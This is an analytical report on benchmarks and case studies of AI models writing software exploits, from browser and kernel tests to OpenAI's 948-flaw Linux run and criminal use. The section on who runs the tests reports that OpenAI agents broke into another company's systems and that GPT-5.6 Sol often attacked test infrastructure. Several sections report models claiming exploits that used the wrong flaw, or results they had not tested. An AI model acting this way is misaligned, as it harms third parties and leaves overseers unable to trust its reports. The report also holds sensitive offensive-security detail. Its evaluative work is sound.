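OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous flagship), and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 13.4% and 17.5% from May. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol with no time limit, although it says they work fast enough for this to make little difference. The set of flaws has also changed. *It was in the system card* (Bax, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version for Opus 5 had 869 flaws instead of 898. OpenAI's table gives only one figure per model, so readers can't see how many of the exploits would still work with defences on. The models have surely improved, but it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the extra time.

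OpenAI's specialised security models are even harder to rank. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, well above the newer but general-purpose Sol. In August OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than both, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber with "a 51% relative improvement" over GPT-5.6-Cyber, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting score, since a 51% relative improvement could lift a model from 30% to about 45%, or from 40% to about 60%.

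### Where models get stuck

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits exploitation into 16 steps, from running the faulty line of code to running any code the attacker likes. This shows how close a failed attempt came, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't. A program, not a model, checks each step. To get credit for reading forbidden memory, for example, an exploit has to return a random number that the test has just placed there. It has to pass in three rounds with different memory layouts, so a lucky guess or a copied address isn't enough.

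The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8. The model receives the fix and a short description but no input that triggers the flaw, which is close to the position of someone attacking a copy that lacks a published fix. All of V8's normal defences are on, including its heap sandbox, which isolates the memory holding a web page's objects from the rest of the program. Each model gets three tries per flaw, with up to 300 turns per try. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The table shows how many flaws each model took to each stage in its best try.

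| Stage reached, of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Controlled memory inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Reached memory outside the heap sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview did about a third better than GPT-5.5 at causing crashes, but the gap was much wider at escaping the heap sandbox, which stopped every publicly available model on almost every flaw. When Lee and Brumley let GPT-5.5 use OpenAI's own coding tool instead of their plain one, it exploited one flaw to run code of its choice. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard later credited GPT-5.5 with two.

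Even on the flaws it could exploit, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in only two tries out of three. Each try cost about $204, which comes to roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws when failed tries are included.

Running code inside V8 gives an attacker something like control of one browser tab, which is still confined by Chrome's outer sandbox. Brumley also warns against applying the results to other kinds of software. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that the same models might perform differently on a web application, but he doesn't predict whether they would do better or worse.

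### A perfect score on old flaws

By September the ExploitBench scores had jumped. OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Opus 5. (78.5% of 41 isn't a whole number, so the score is presumably an average over tries or steps, not a count of flaws.)

All of those flaws were public, and some had published exploits, so OpenAI worried that the models might have memorised them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a newer test that the company built from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On this test, Astra succeeded in running its own code 39.0% of the time. Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limit on turns.

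The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much of Astra's success came from memory, because the two tests differ in other ways. The newer one covers 13 recent releases of Chrome, which may be better defended, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all. With so few flaws, two or three unusually hard ones would also change the score a lot. The fall does show that the 100% score didn't mean Astra could exploit any known flaw in V8. Still, 39% on flaws no more than about three months old is a strong result. While working on the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

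Other evidence suggests that memory isn't the main reason the best models succeed. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read through Mythos Preview's logs. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the model reproduced one flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for over a year. For another flaw, it used an approach that Lee and a colleague had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex.

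To control for memorisation, Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 thefts from smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 12 cases when given eight tries at each in a simulation. Smart contracts are small programs without a browser's memory defences, so the result is better evidence that the model doesn't depend on memorisation than that it can exploit kernels.

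### The Firefox 147 test

Anthropic has repeated one test on successive models. In early 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues first gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in Firefox 147 and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the computer. Two of several hundred attempts worked, at a total cost of about $4,000. Carlini and colleagues then repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor another 29 times. The later figures come from Bax, who takes them from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

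| Model | Working exploits | Tries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | several hundred | Ben Asher and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview | 181 | a repeat of the Opus 4.6 test | Carlini and colleagues |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 250 | Bax |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 250 | Bax |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 250 | Bax |

If Mythos Preview also had 250 tries, it succeeded in 72% of them, which would put it between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. But the two halves of the table may describe slightly different tests. Bax writes of turning "crash categories" into exploits, while in the original test models were given individual flaws and had to gain access to a file. Bax's figures are also second-hand and come from an article he drafted with Claude's help, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Still, different rules alone couldn't plausibly explain an increase from two successes to 221, so the upward trend isn't in doubt.

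These figures make the later models sound more capable than they are. The percentages are shares of tries, and many tries start from the same flaw, so 88% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 can exploit 88% of Firefox flaws. In the N-day study, Mythos Preview started from the fixes and exploited eight of 18 flaws. The later models may also have had an advantage, because Mozilla had published fixes for most of the flaws behind their percentages by the time Anthropic tested the models.

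Ben Asher and colleagues removed some of Firefox's defences from the test, most importantly the sandbox. They say the full set would have stopped the two exploits Opus 4.6 wrote. The later exploits have the same limitation if Anthropic kept the reduced defences.

### Tests with no known flaw

Tests on fully patched software avoid the memorisation problem. In one such test, Carlini and colleagues used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. A model gets one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where data enters a program, with no hint about where a flaw might be. The researchers grade the worst crash it causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over which instructions the program runs next.

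Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many in tiers 1 and 2 (595), plus a handful in tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5, complete control, ten times, which the other two models never did. Those ten are only about one in 700 entry points, and tier 5 is still one step short of a finished exploit. Bax reports top scores on four targets for Opus 5 and 13 for Mythos 5 but doesn't give the number of tries, so 13 may not be an improvement on ten.

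*FrontierCyber*, from the security firm Irregular, is closer to what an attacker faces. Its challenges are built on real phones, databases, browsers and network services, in current versions where possible. The model gets a goal, such as reading a phone's contacts from an app that lacks permission, and no hint about how to reach it. The test system reveals a hidden value only if the model reaches the goal. Irregular keeps the normal defences on where its equipment allows.

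In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. While working on them, Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
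| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These difficulty grades don't seem very reliable. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. Irregular has to estimate difficulty in advance because nobody knows the solution, and it says that any single estimate may be wrong. The total of 86 is therefore more informative than the breakdown by difficulty, except for the zeros at the highest grade.

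Irregular concludes that Astra couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also says the model went from ordinary user to administrator on a hardened operating system. Both accounts could be right, since the targets differed and the experts may have given the model more help. In Irregular's browser case, the sandbox was off.

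Irregular's results also go out of date quickly. A challenge becomes easier once somebody publishes the flaw behind it and may become impossible once the vendor fixes it. The company therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, so the 86 can't be compared with a result from next spring.

### Breaking into a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models independently of their developers, but mostly on moving between machines in simulated networks, called cyber ranges, rather than on writing exploits. One range requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten tries. These older ranges have common weaknesses, such as outdated software, so a model can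 get through without developing a new exploit for a memory error.

AISI tried to make its newest cyber range, Zero Energy, a well-defended company network, and planted no route into it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, all with their safeguards off. The models had to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of an administrator in the company's research division. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

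These are the most consistent results for any hard test in this section, and the models had to devise new techniques. But a mistake in the network's set-up let them reach internal systems from the start, without breaking in first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limitations. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, AISI had to turn off one of Windows's main protections for passwords, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15 hours, which would give a real security team time to notice. AISI plans to correct the starting position in the next version.

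### Who runs the tests

Academics designed ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but Anthropic ran its own models on both. It gave the ExploitBench researchers the full logs, and they verified the results. ExploitGym normally uses two models as judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and people settle disagreements. For the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs, Claude was the only judge. In a check against human reviewers, Claude wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that had used some other flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count, which is too few to change the overall result.

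Anthropic alone produced the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz results. OpenAI produced the September scores for its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Irregular worked with OpenAI on the Astra assessment. Outsiders can't easily repeat tests on models they can't use. The results may still be right, and a company about to release a dangerous model has some reason not to exaggerate what it can do.

Models can also cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then built a simulation to test whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in about half of the tests (OpenAI has published both 48% and 56%), and Astra never did. A hidden value is a reliable test of an exploit only if the model can't get the value another way, so someone has to read the logs of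 successful runs.

Almost all of these scores come from models with their safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. In OpenAI's test of requests for exploits and similar work, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% and the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%. The benchmark scores therefore apply to vetted customers, the developers and anyone who gets around the filters.

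### Do any of them test for missing backports?

None of the benchmarks above tests whether a model can identify the upstream fixes missing from a downstream copy. The 11 other benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compare with ExploitGym cover hacking puzzles, reproducing flaws, writing patches and writing secure code. A benchmark for finding missing backports may exist elsewhere, but the well-known ones don't measure that skill.

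Some tests measure parts of the job of finding missing security fixes and writing exploits for them. ExploitBench gives the model a published fix and a vulnerable build, but the build is unmodified upstream code. FrontierCyber includes some old versions with known flaws, which Irregular labels separately because exploiting a known flaw is a different skill from finding a new one. CyberGym led to the discovery of 18 incomplete patches, which are similar to partial backports, although finding them wasn't a goal of the research.

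SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a compiled program does, a skill an attacker would need to check a product for a missing fix when its source code isn't available. OpenAI reports scores of 88.0% for Astra, 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Opus 5. SRE-Bench doesn't test whether the model can then correctly tell if a fix is missing. The patch-detection tests of PatchAlign and Lares covered that, but on programs that the researchers had compiled from upstream code.

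A proper benchmark would need real downstream copies of the code, a verified list of the fixes each copy lacks, and many fixes that are already in place, so that false alarms count against the model. Making that list is slow because someone has to check whether each copy has each fix, including copies with misleading version numbers. They also have to report any real gaps to the maintainers before publishing the test.

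## How much of the work do models do without people?

When a company says that its model exploited a flaw "autonomously", it usually means that nobody helped after the first instruction. The term doesn't cover what people did before that instruction or after the model finished. An attack involves at least five tasks: choosing the target, finding the flaw, writing the exploit, checking that it works, and judging how much it matters. The table shows who did each task in some of the cases described so far.

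| Case | Chose the target | Found the flaw | Wrote the exploit | Checked the result | Judged its importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on the kernel's file-sharing code | A person | Model | Nobody | A person | A person |
| Escape from UTM | People | Model | Model, over about a dozen prompts | People | People |
| Attack on Discord | A person | A person, from published fixes | Model, with 20 hours of human help | A person | A person |
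| OpenBSD crash | People | Model | Nobody | Models, then people | Models, then people |
| Anthropic's Firefox N-day test | People | Already public | Model | An automatic test | Mozilla |

People chose the program in all five cases. The models did most of the work of finding missing fixes and writing exploits, where a crash or a leaked secret shows whether an attempt worked. There is no similar test for whether real servers use the settings an attack needs, and people made most of those judgements.

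### One FreeBSD flaw, two exploits

Two teams gave Claude models very different amounts of human help in attacking the same flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is a memory error in kernel code that handles secure logins to a file server. An attacker can use it to take control of the machine remotely. FreeBSD's developers published an advisory on 26 March 2026 that credited Nicholas Carlini "using Claude".

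Three days later, the security firm Calif gave Claude the advisory, asked it to set up a vulnerable machine and trigger the flaw, and then asked for an exploit. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* reports that this took about eight hours in total, and that Claude was working for about four of them. The person was away for much of the day. The post calls the model only "Claude", but it was probably Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

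Calif published all 44 messages the person typed. In roughly a dozen, the person only asked for a better write-up or a tidier program. In others, they gave Claude real direction, such as reminding it that this version of FreeBSD doesn't load its kernel at a random location, pointing it to an older exploit that had solved a similar problem, and telling it to work in stages and keep notes. In a few, they rejected plans that no remote attacker could use, such as one that required prior access to the machine.

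Claude did the technical work. The attack code was too long for one network message, so Claude split it across 15 messages and kept the server running between them. When its first estimate of the memory layout proved wrong, it worked out the right one from crash records. Calif says that both of Claude's exploits "worked on the first try". That can only refer to the finished versions, because the messages exchanged with Claude show a long series of repairs.

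Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview needed none of this help and wrote an exploit for FreeBSD's file server after a single request to look for a vulnerability. It did two of the five jobs, finding the flaw and writing the exploit, while Calif's Claude started from an advisory that gave the flaw's location.

Both the model and the amount of help changed between the two attempts, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without the messages from Calif's researcher. But Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6's success rate at writing exploits without help was near zero in their internal tests, so the 44 messages probably mattered.

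FreeBSD was also a fairly easy target. It left its kernel at a predictable location and didn't protect the affected memory with a canary, a marker value that reveals an overwrite. A reader commented under Calif's post that the model had matched the exploit development of the 1990s. That seems a fair description of the difficulty, though the exploit would still worry many people who run FreeBSD servers.

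### Choosing which obstacle to attack

Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* describes a harder case. Claude had found a memory error, CVE-2026-27654, in the widely used web server nginx and shown that the error could crash the server. The flaw affects only servers with an unusual configuration. Three people then tried to turn the crash into an exploit, each in a separate session with Claude.

Claude's first exploit let an attacker write any file to places the server process could reach, the most powerful result the flaw could give. It worked in the test set-up, but it required a server that accepted uploads into folders with very long names, nested about twenty levels deep, and hardly any real server does.

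The researchers suggested a less ambitious attack. Instead of writing a new file, it would copy an existing private file to a place where the attacker could download it. Two of them independently suggested this to Claude. In one session Claude said it was impossible, and in the other it produced a working exploit on its first attempt. A researcher working alone who got the first answer might well have dropped the idea.

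The last improvement came while the team was writing its account, when someone asked whether the first exploit needed its deep folders. Claude tried several ways to avoid them and found one that required only a single changed setting, which some servers have for other reasons.

According to Calif, people chose which constraint to attack and Claude did the detailed work. Claude tested ideas faster than the people could, but people came up with both ideas that made the flaw dangerous in practice. Calif acknowledges that Claude may have missed these ideas because of its instructions, since nobody had told it that a server in a test container differs from one that somebody else runs. If so, a better prompt could close part of the gap.

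Claude also made mistakes that a person had to catch. A draft of the write-up said that the second exploit never crashed the server, but Claude hadn't tested this. When the team made Claude try all 16 possible memory alignments, two caused a crash. Claude also miscounted how many characters a 20-character limit left for a file name. Both errors were easy to find once somebody asked, but a run without people would need another way to check for such errors.

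The fix became public on 24 March 2026. That same day, before any advisory had named the affected component, an AI-powered tool that monitors code changes for security fixes used it to produce a proof of concept that triggered a crash, without anyone pointing the tool to the flaw. The tool reached the same stage as Claude had before the three people joined in.

### A researcher with an AI assistant

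*When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, published by STAR Labs, is an intern's account of preparing a Linux exploit for TyphoonPWN 2026. The intern used AI to find a use-after-free in the kernel's packet scheduler (CVE-2026-53264, now fixed), to confirm it with a memory checker, and to speed up the race between processor cores that the attack depends on. The intern writes that the AI found the flaw "without much extra context", but doesn't name the model.

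Turning it into a useful exploit took longer. The first proof used a kind of request that only a real administrator can make, so an ordinary user could not have used it, and the intern had to reach the faulty code by another route. Winning the race took over 15 minutes at first and about five seconds after several rounds of improvement. The finished exploit worked in all ten runs on the intern's laptop.

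The STAR Labs post credits AI with helping on the race but doesn't separate the AI's ideas from the intern's. It calls the AI "still lacking in reasoning ability" and says human judgement was crucial in the fine-tuning, but it gives no example of bad reasoning. Calif's account is better evidence of poor reasoning because it shows the errors. The STAR Labs post does give an example of the fine-tuning. At one stage the exploit kept crashing after its main step had succeeded, and the intern needed a lot of debugging to discover that the exploit itself was damaging neighbouring memory.

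Finding flaws, by contrast, had become so easy that the intern compared work on new bugs to N-day analysis. The intern found another flaw by searching for the same faulty pattern elsewhere in the kernel. But other people could easily find the same flaws, and another researcher had reported the packet-scheduler flaw two days before the contest.

### Help that people give in advance

People can also build their guidance into the scaffold, where it is no longer visible as help. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a workflow whose first task was to reproduce an OpenBSD flaw. A person steered that run by hand, then used the experience to improve the workflow's prompts and note-keeping. The person also set the order of testing, from a single function to several components to a complete virtual machine. The next investigations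 ran without manual steering.

Those later runs were autonomous in the usual sense, but they benefited from what the person had learned from the first one. Other builders have put far more work into their scaffolds. *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes* describes a "grossly overengineered" team of agents that organises its own work and has found more than 20 flaws with CVE numbers.

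Stronger models seem to need less human help. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD used a one-paragraph prompt and a fairly simple scaffold. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find remote code execution flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They don't say how many such requests failed. The engineers also had experienced colleagues and ready-made tools at the company that built the model, so an equally untrained outsider might do worse.

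### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

The largest published example of this kind of automation is from OpenAI. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that a system running on an unreleased model found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The mid-October run used $1,213,430 in API credits, which pay for access to OpenAI's models.

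People chose the Linux kernel, and agents then chose which parts of it to examine. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, the agents selected 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines of code, roughly 7% of the kernel. They picked security-relevant code that a user with few privileges could reach. This rules out many bugs that no attacker could trigger before agents spend time on them.

The numbers for the later stages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*.

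| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by agents | 2,308 |
| Reproduced in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents produced the 2,308 candidates within 12 hours, and other agents reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%) in 30 hours. That is a high share for a search through real code, where false alarms are usually common. The share of real flaws may be even higher. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that wrong analysis by the model accounted for just 3% of the 584 candidates that the agents failed to reproduce. Some of the others may have needed hardware or timing that a virtual machine couldn't provide.

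The exploits targeted machines running an ordinary desktop distribution with its standard protections on. The agents also produced 291 proofs of concept that leaked information without giving control. OpenAI counts 10 exploitation techniques as new, and outside experts in kernel exploitation told the company they hadn't seen them before. Help Net Security says OpenAI identified these techniques in a sample of 166 exploits.

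The system then wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws. Its instructions included looking for variants of the flaw, so that the patch wouldn't fix a mistake in one place and leave it in another. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) stresses that these patches are proposals for the maintainers to assess. A patch that blocks one exploit can still be incomplete or break something else.

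At the end, OpenAI's security researchers review each exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. The scan and the manual analysis together took ten days. If the researchers reviewed all 948 flaws in that time, they averaged about 95 a day, which would require either a large team or fairly brief reviews.

The agents found the flaws and wrote the exploits with little or no help, and did a first round of checking and rating. People chose the project and made the final decisions about which flaws were real and which were urgent. Anthropic divides the work similarly, but Carlini and colleagues warn that they may eventually have to relax their requirement for human review because the model finds so many flaws. They promise to announce any change in advance.

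### What OpenAI counted as a flaw

Several exploits can attack the same flaw. For example, two agents may reach one faulty function by different routes and each write an exploit that gains full control. OpenAI grouped the exploits by the flaw behind them, which reduced the count from 1,169 to 948. TechRadar describes this step slightly differently, saying it also removed false positives.

Grouping exploits by flaw requires judgement. If a missing check in one shared function affects three drivers, a maintainer who repairs the function would count one flaw, while someone who patches each driver separately might count three. A different grouping could raise or lower the total number of flaws, but not above 1,169, the number of exploits.

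The rule also counts a flaw only if an exploit for it gained full control. An exploit that gives an ordinary user administrator rights is stronger evidence of a serious flaw than a severity rating is. Anthropic's April figure of "thousands" of serious flaws relies mainly on the model's own severity ratings, most of which nobody had reviewed.

A working exploit must also use the assigned flaw. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained control through a different zero-day. Such an error attributes the attack to the assigned bug, which may not allow it. It also hides the flaw that was actually exploited, so a maintainer could fix the assigned bug and leave the machine just as vulnerable.

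Models quite often exploit a flaw other than the intended one, as the ExploitGym results showed. After the early run, OpenAI tightened its instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended bug. Without that check, a 10% error rate would have affected about 117 of the 1,169 exploits.

### How many of the flaws were new?

By the end of the ten days, kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws upstream and were preparing patches for 43. Another 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, they add up to 403, or 43%. At most 545 were still unknown to the public.

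Infobae's account suggests that the maintainers made this progress on their own, and OpenAI thanked the wider security community for its findings. The overlap is good evidence that many of the flaws are real, since other people had found them separately. But "948 zero-days" is a poor description of the result, because someone could have learned of a large part of the list by following the kernel's mailing lists and commits, without spending $1.2 million.

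If OpenAI's agents and other researchers found hundreds of the same flaws within weeks, a hostile group with a comparable model would probably find many of them too. OpenAI advises treating an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches as equivalent to administrator access for a well-resourced attacker. This advice goes further than the run's evidence supports, because the exploits worked on one desktop set-up and other machines may not include the affected code.

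### Are the exploits worth $66 million?

OpenAI compared its costs with the prizes at two hacking contests. Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux exploit of this type, and TyphoonPWN $70,000. Multiplying these prizes by 948 gives a range of $18.9 million to $66.3 million, or 16 to 55 times what the run cost. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* went further and said that finding the flaws with humans would have cost OpenAI over $66 million.

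No contest pays that way. According to the STAR Labs intern's account of TyphoonPWN in 2026, the first three entrants to take over the machine won $70,000, $35,000 and $17,500, and then the organisers closed the category. The intern was eighth in a queue of 11 and never got to demonstrate a working exploit. An entrant with 948 exploits who won all three prizes would have earned $122,500, about a tenth of OpenAI's API bill.

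The high prices also depend on scarcity. An organiser offers $70,000 for a single exploit, but nobody would keep paying that for the nine-hundredth. Contests are generally for flaws that nobody has reported, which would rule out many of the 403. Prizes don't reflect the cost of employing a researcher, so they can't show how much OpenAI saved.

In a smaller test, OpenAI ran the system on an adapted version of the target in Google's kernelCTF programme. The target kernel is hardened and exposes less code to attack. In 112 hours, the system produced 21 exploits that gained full control, using $32,936 in API credits. OpenAI estimates that the exploits would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them all.

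The condition matters, but the estimate is at least believable, because kernelCTF had accepted 26 such zero-day exploits in 2026. The reward for each was roughly $71,000, so a single accepted exploit would have covered OpenAI's API costs for this test. But the 21 exploits would nearly equal the programme's whole intake for the year, and Google would have good reason to lower its rewards if submissions on that scale became normal.

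For judging what an attacker would have to spend, the cost per exploit is more useful than any prize.

| Run | Exploits counted | API cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
| October, unreleased model | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |
| Adapted kernelCTF target | 21 | $32,936 | about $1,570 |

These averages include the cost of failed searches and attempts, which the $50 figure for OpenBSD leaves out. They exclude the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its output. An attacker could skip most of the review, but would still need the scaffold and a model that would do the work. OpenAI calls its costs an upper bound because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper, but that bound covers only the API credits.

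An attacker also needs only one exploit, and couldn't necessarily get one for $1,280. That figure is an average: the cost of searching 5,034 targets divided by 948 successes. Someone who could afford to search only a few targets might find nothing, although the run had roughly one success for every five targets, which is far better odds than for the OpenBSD flaw.

### How much better than before?

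OpenAI says the October run found more than five times as many flaws of this type as the July run with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though developers had spent three months strengthening the code. The July figures in the table above come from ENTER.CO. Compared with those figures, the October run found 5.7 times as many flaws but cost 2.4 times as much, so it produced about 2.4 times as many exploits per dollar.

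That ratio doesn't isolate the model's improvement either. It may understate the improvement, because the easiest flaws usually turn up first and doubling a budget rarely doubles the finds. But it could overstate the improvement if OpenAI also improved the scaffold between the runs, or if the October run found unfixed flaws from July again.

The June and October totals are hard to compare, though the increase looks much larger. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5* (2026) lists 24 Linux exploits that gained full control and eight that leaked kernel memory addresses. TechRadar attributes the 24 to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would make the October total nearly 40 times as high. But the 24 came from a wider programme that also covered FreeBSD, OpenBSD and other software, and the article doesn't give a budget.

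Better models may not explain the whole increase. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on ExploitGym than the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber, yet in July it produced 166 exploits, compared with the earlier model's 24. OpenAI probably searched much harder in July or used a better system, and the same may be true of October.

All 948 flaws require an account on the machine, so they aren't evidence of comparable progress in attacks over a network. A local attacker can run programs, observe how the kernel reacts and try again, while a remote one can only send data and see what comes back. In April, Mythos Preview failed to exploit Linux remotely, although it wrote the remote FreeBSD exploit without help. The agents in *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes* later found two errors in the kernel's file-sharing code that let a remote attacker write outside the intended memory, which is still well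 short of controlling the machine. Anthropic's October attack did take control of a Linux machine over a network, but it was a single attack, not one of hundreds from a ten-day run.

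## Are attackers already gaining from this?

To produce its 948 Linux exploits, OpenAI could switch off its model's safeguards, run huge numbers of agents and have specialists review the results. Criminals and spies rarely can do all of that, and they don't publish their results. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from tools they left exposed, attempts recorded on decoy servers, and investigations after a break-in. This evidence shows that attackers now use models to write exploits, often for flaws that already have a fix, but much less is known about how many victims they have reached that way.

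### A zero-day exploit written with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes well-known criminals who planned together to attack many machines at once. Their exploit used a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for managing servers through a web browser. An attacker with a valid username and password could use it to skip two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password. Google reported the flaw to the vendor, which has issued a fix.

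Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help find the flaw and write the exploit. The main evidence is the style of the script, which had tutorial-like comments, detailed help menus, a textbook layout and an apparently made-up severity score. The type of flaw is also consistent with a model's involvement. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule about the second check. Fuzzers tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, but a model can find them by reading the code.

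The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and doesn't name another.

The criminals may never have used the exploit successfully. Google says its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use", and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* says the criminals deployed it in the wild, which goes further than Google's account.

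Google also found state-backed groups using models to study published flaws. One of them, a North Korean group that Google calls APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and check proofs of concept. Google says this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

### From a new patch to an attack

In early September, Google hadn't seen attackers run a fully automated attack against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November, Google announced that it had seen one. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the system, exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed. When the developers of a popular web application announce a patch, its AI agents compare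 the code before and after, look for the flaw, write an exploit and run it without human involvement. This is the same kind of work as in Anthropic's N-day study, but it targets web applications, which are usually easier to attack than a browser or a kernel.

The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden programs for controlling a hacked web server. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gives no number of victims and doesn't establish that an exploit from this system led to the stolen data, so the operator could have stolen it by ordinary means. A note in the configuration file, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026),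 calls the system a "pilot", so Google may have caught it early.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* reports the discovery and also advertises the company's security products. Google is more cautious in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, where it expects *sophisticated* attacks of this kind within three to six months. This implies that it doesn't think they have arrived yet.

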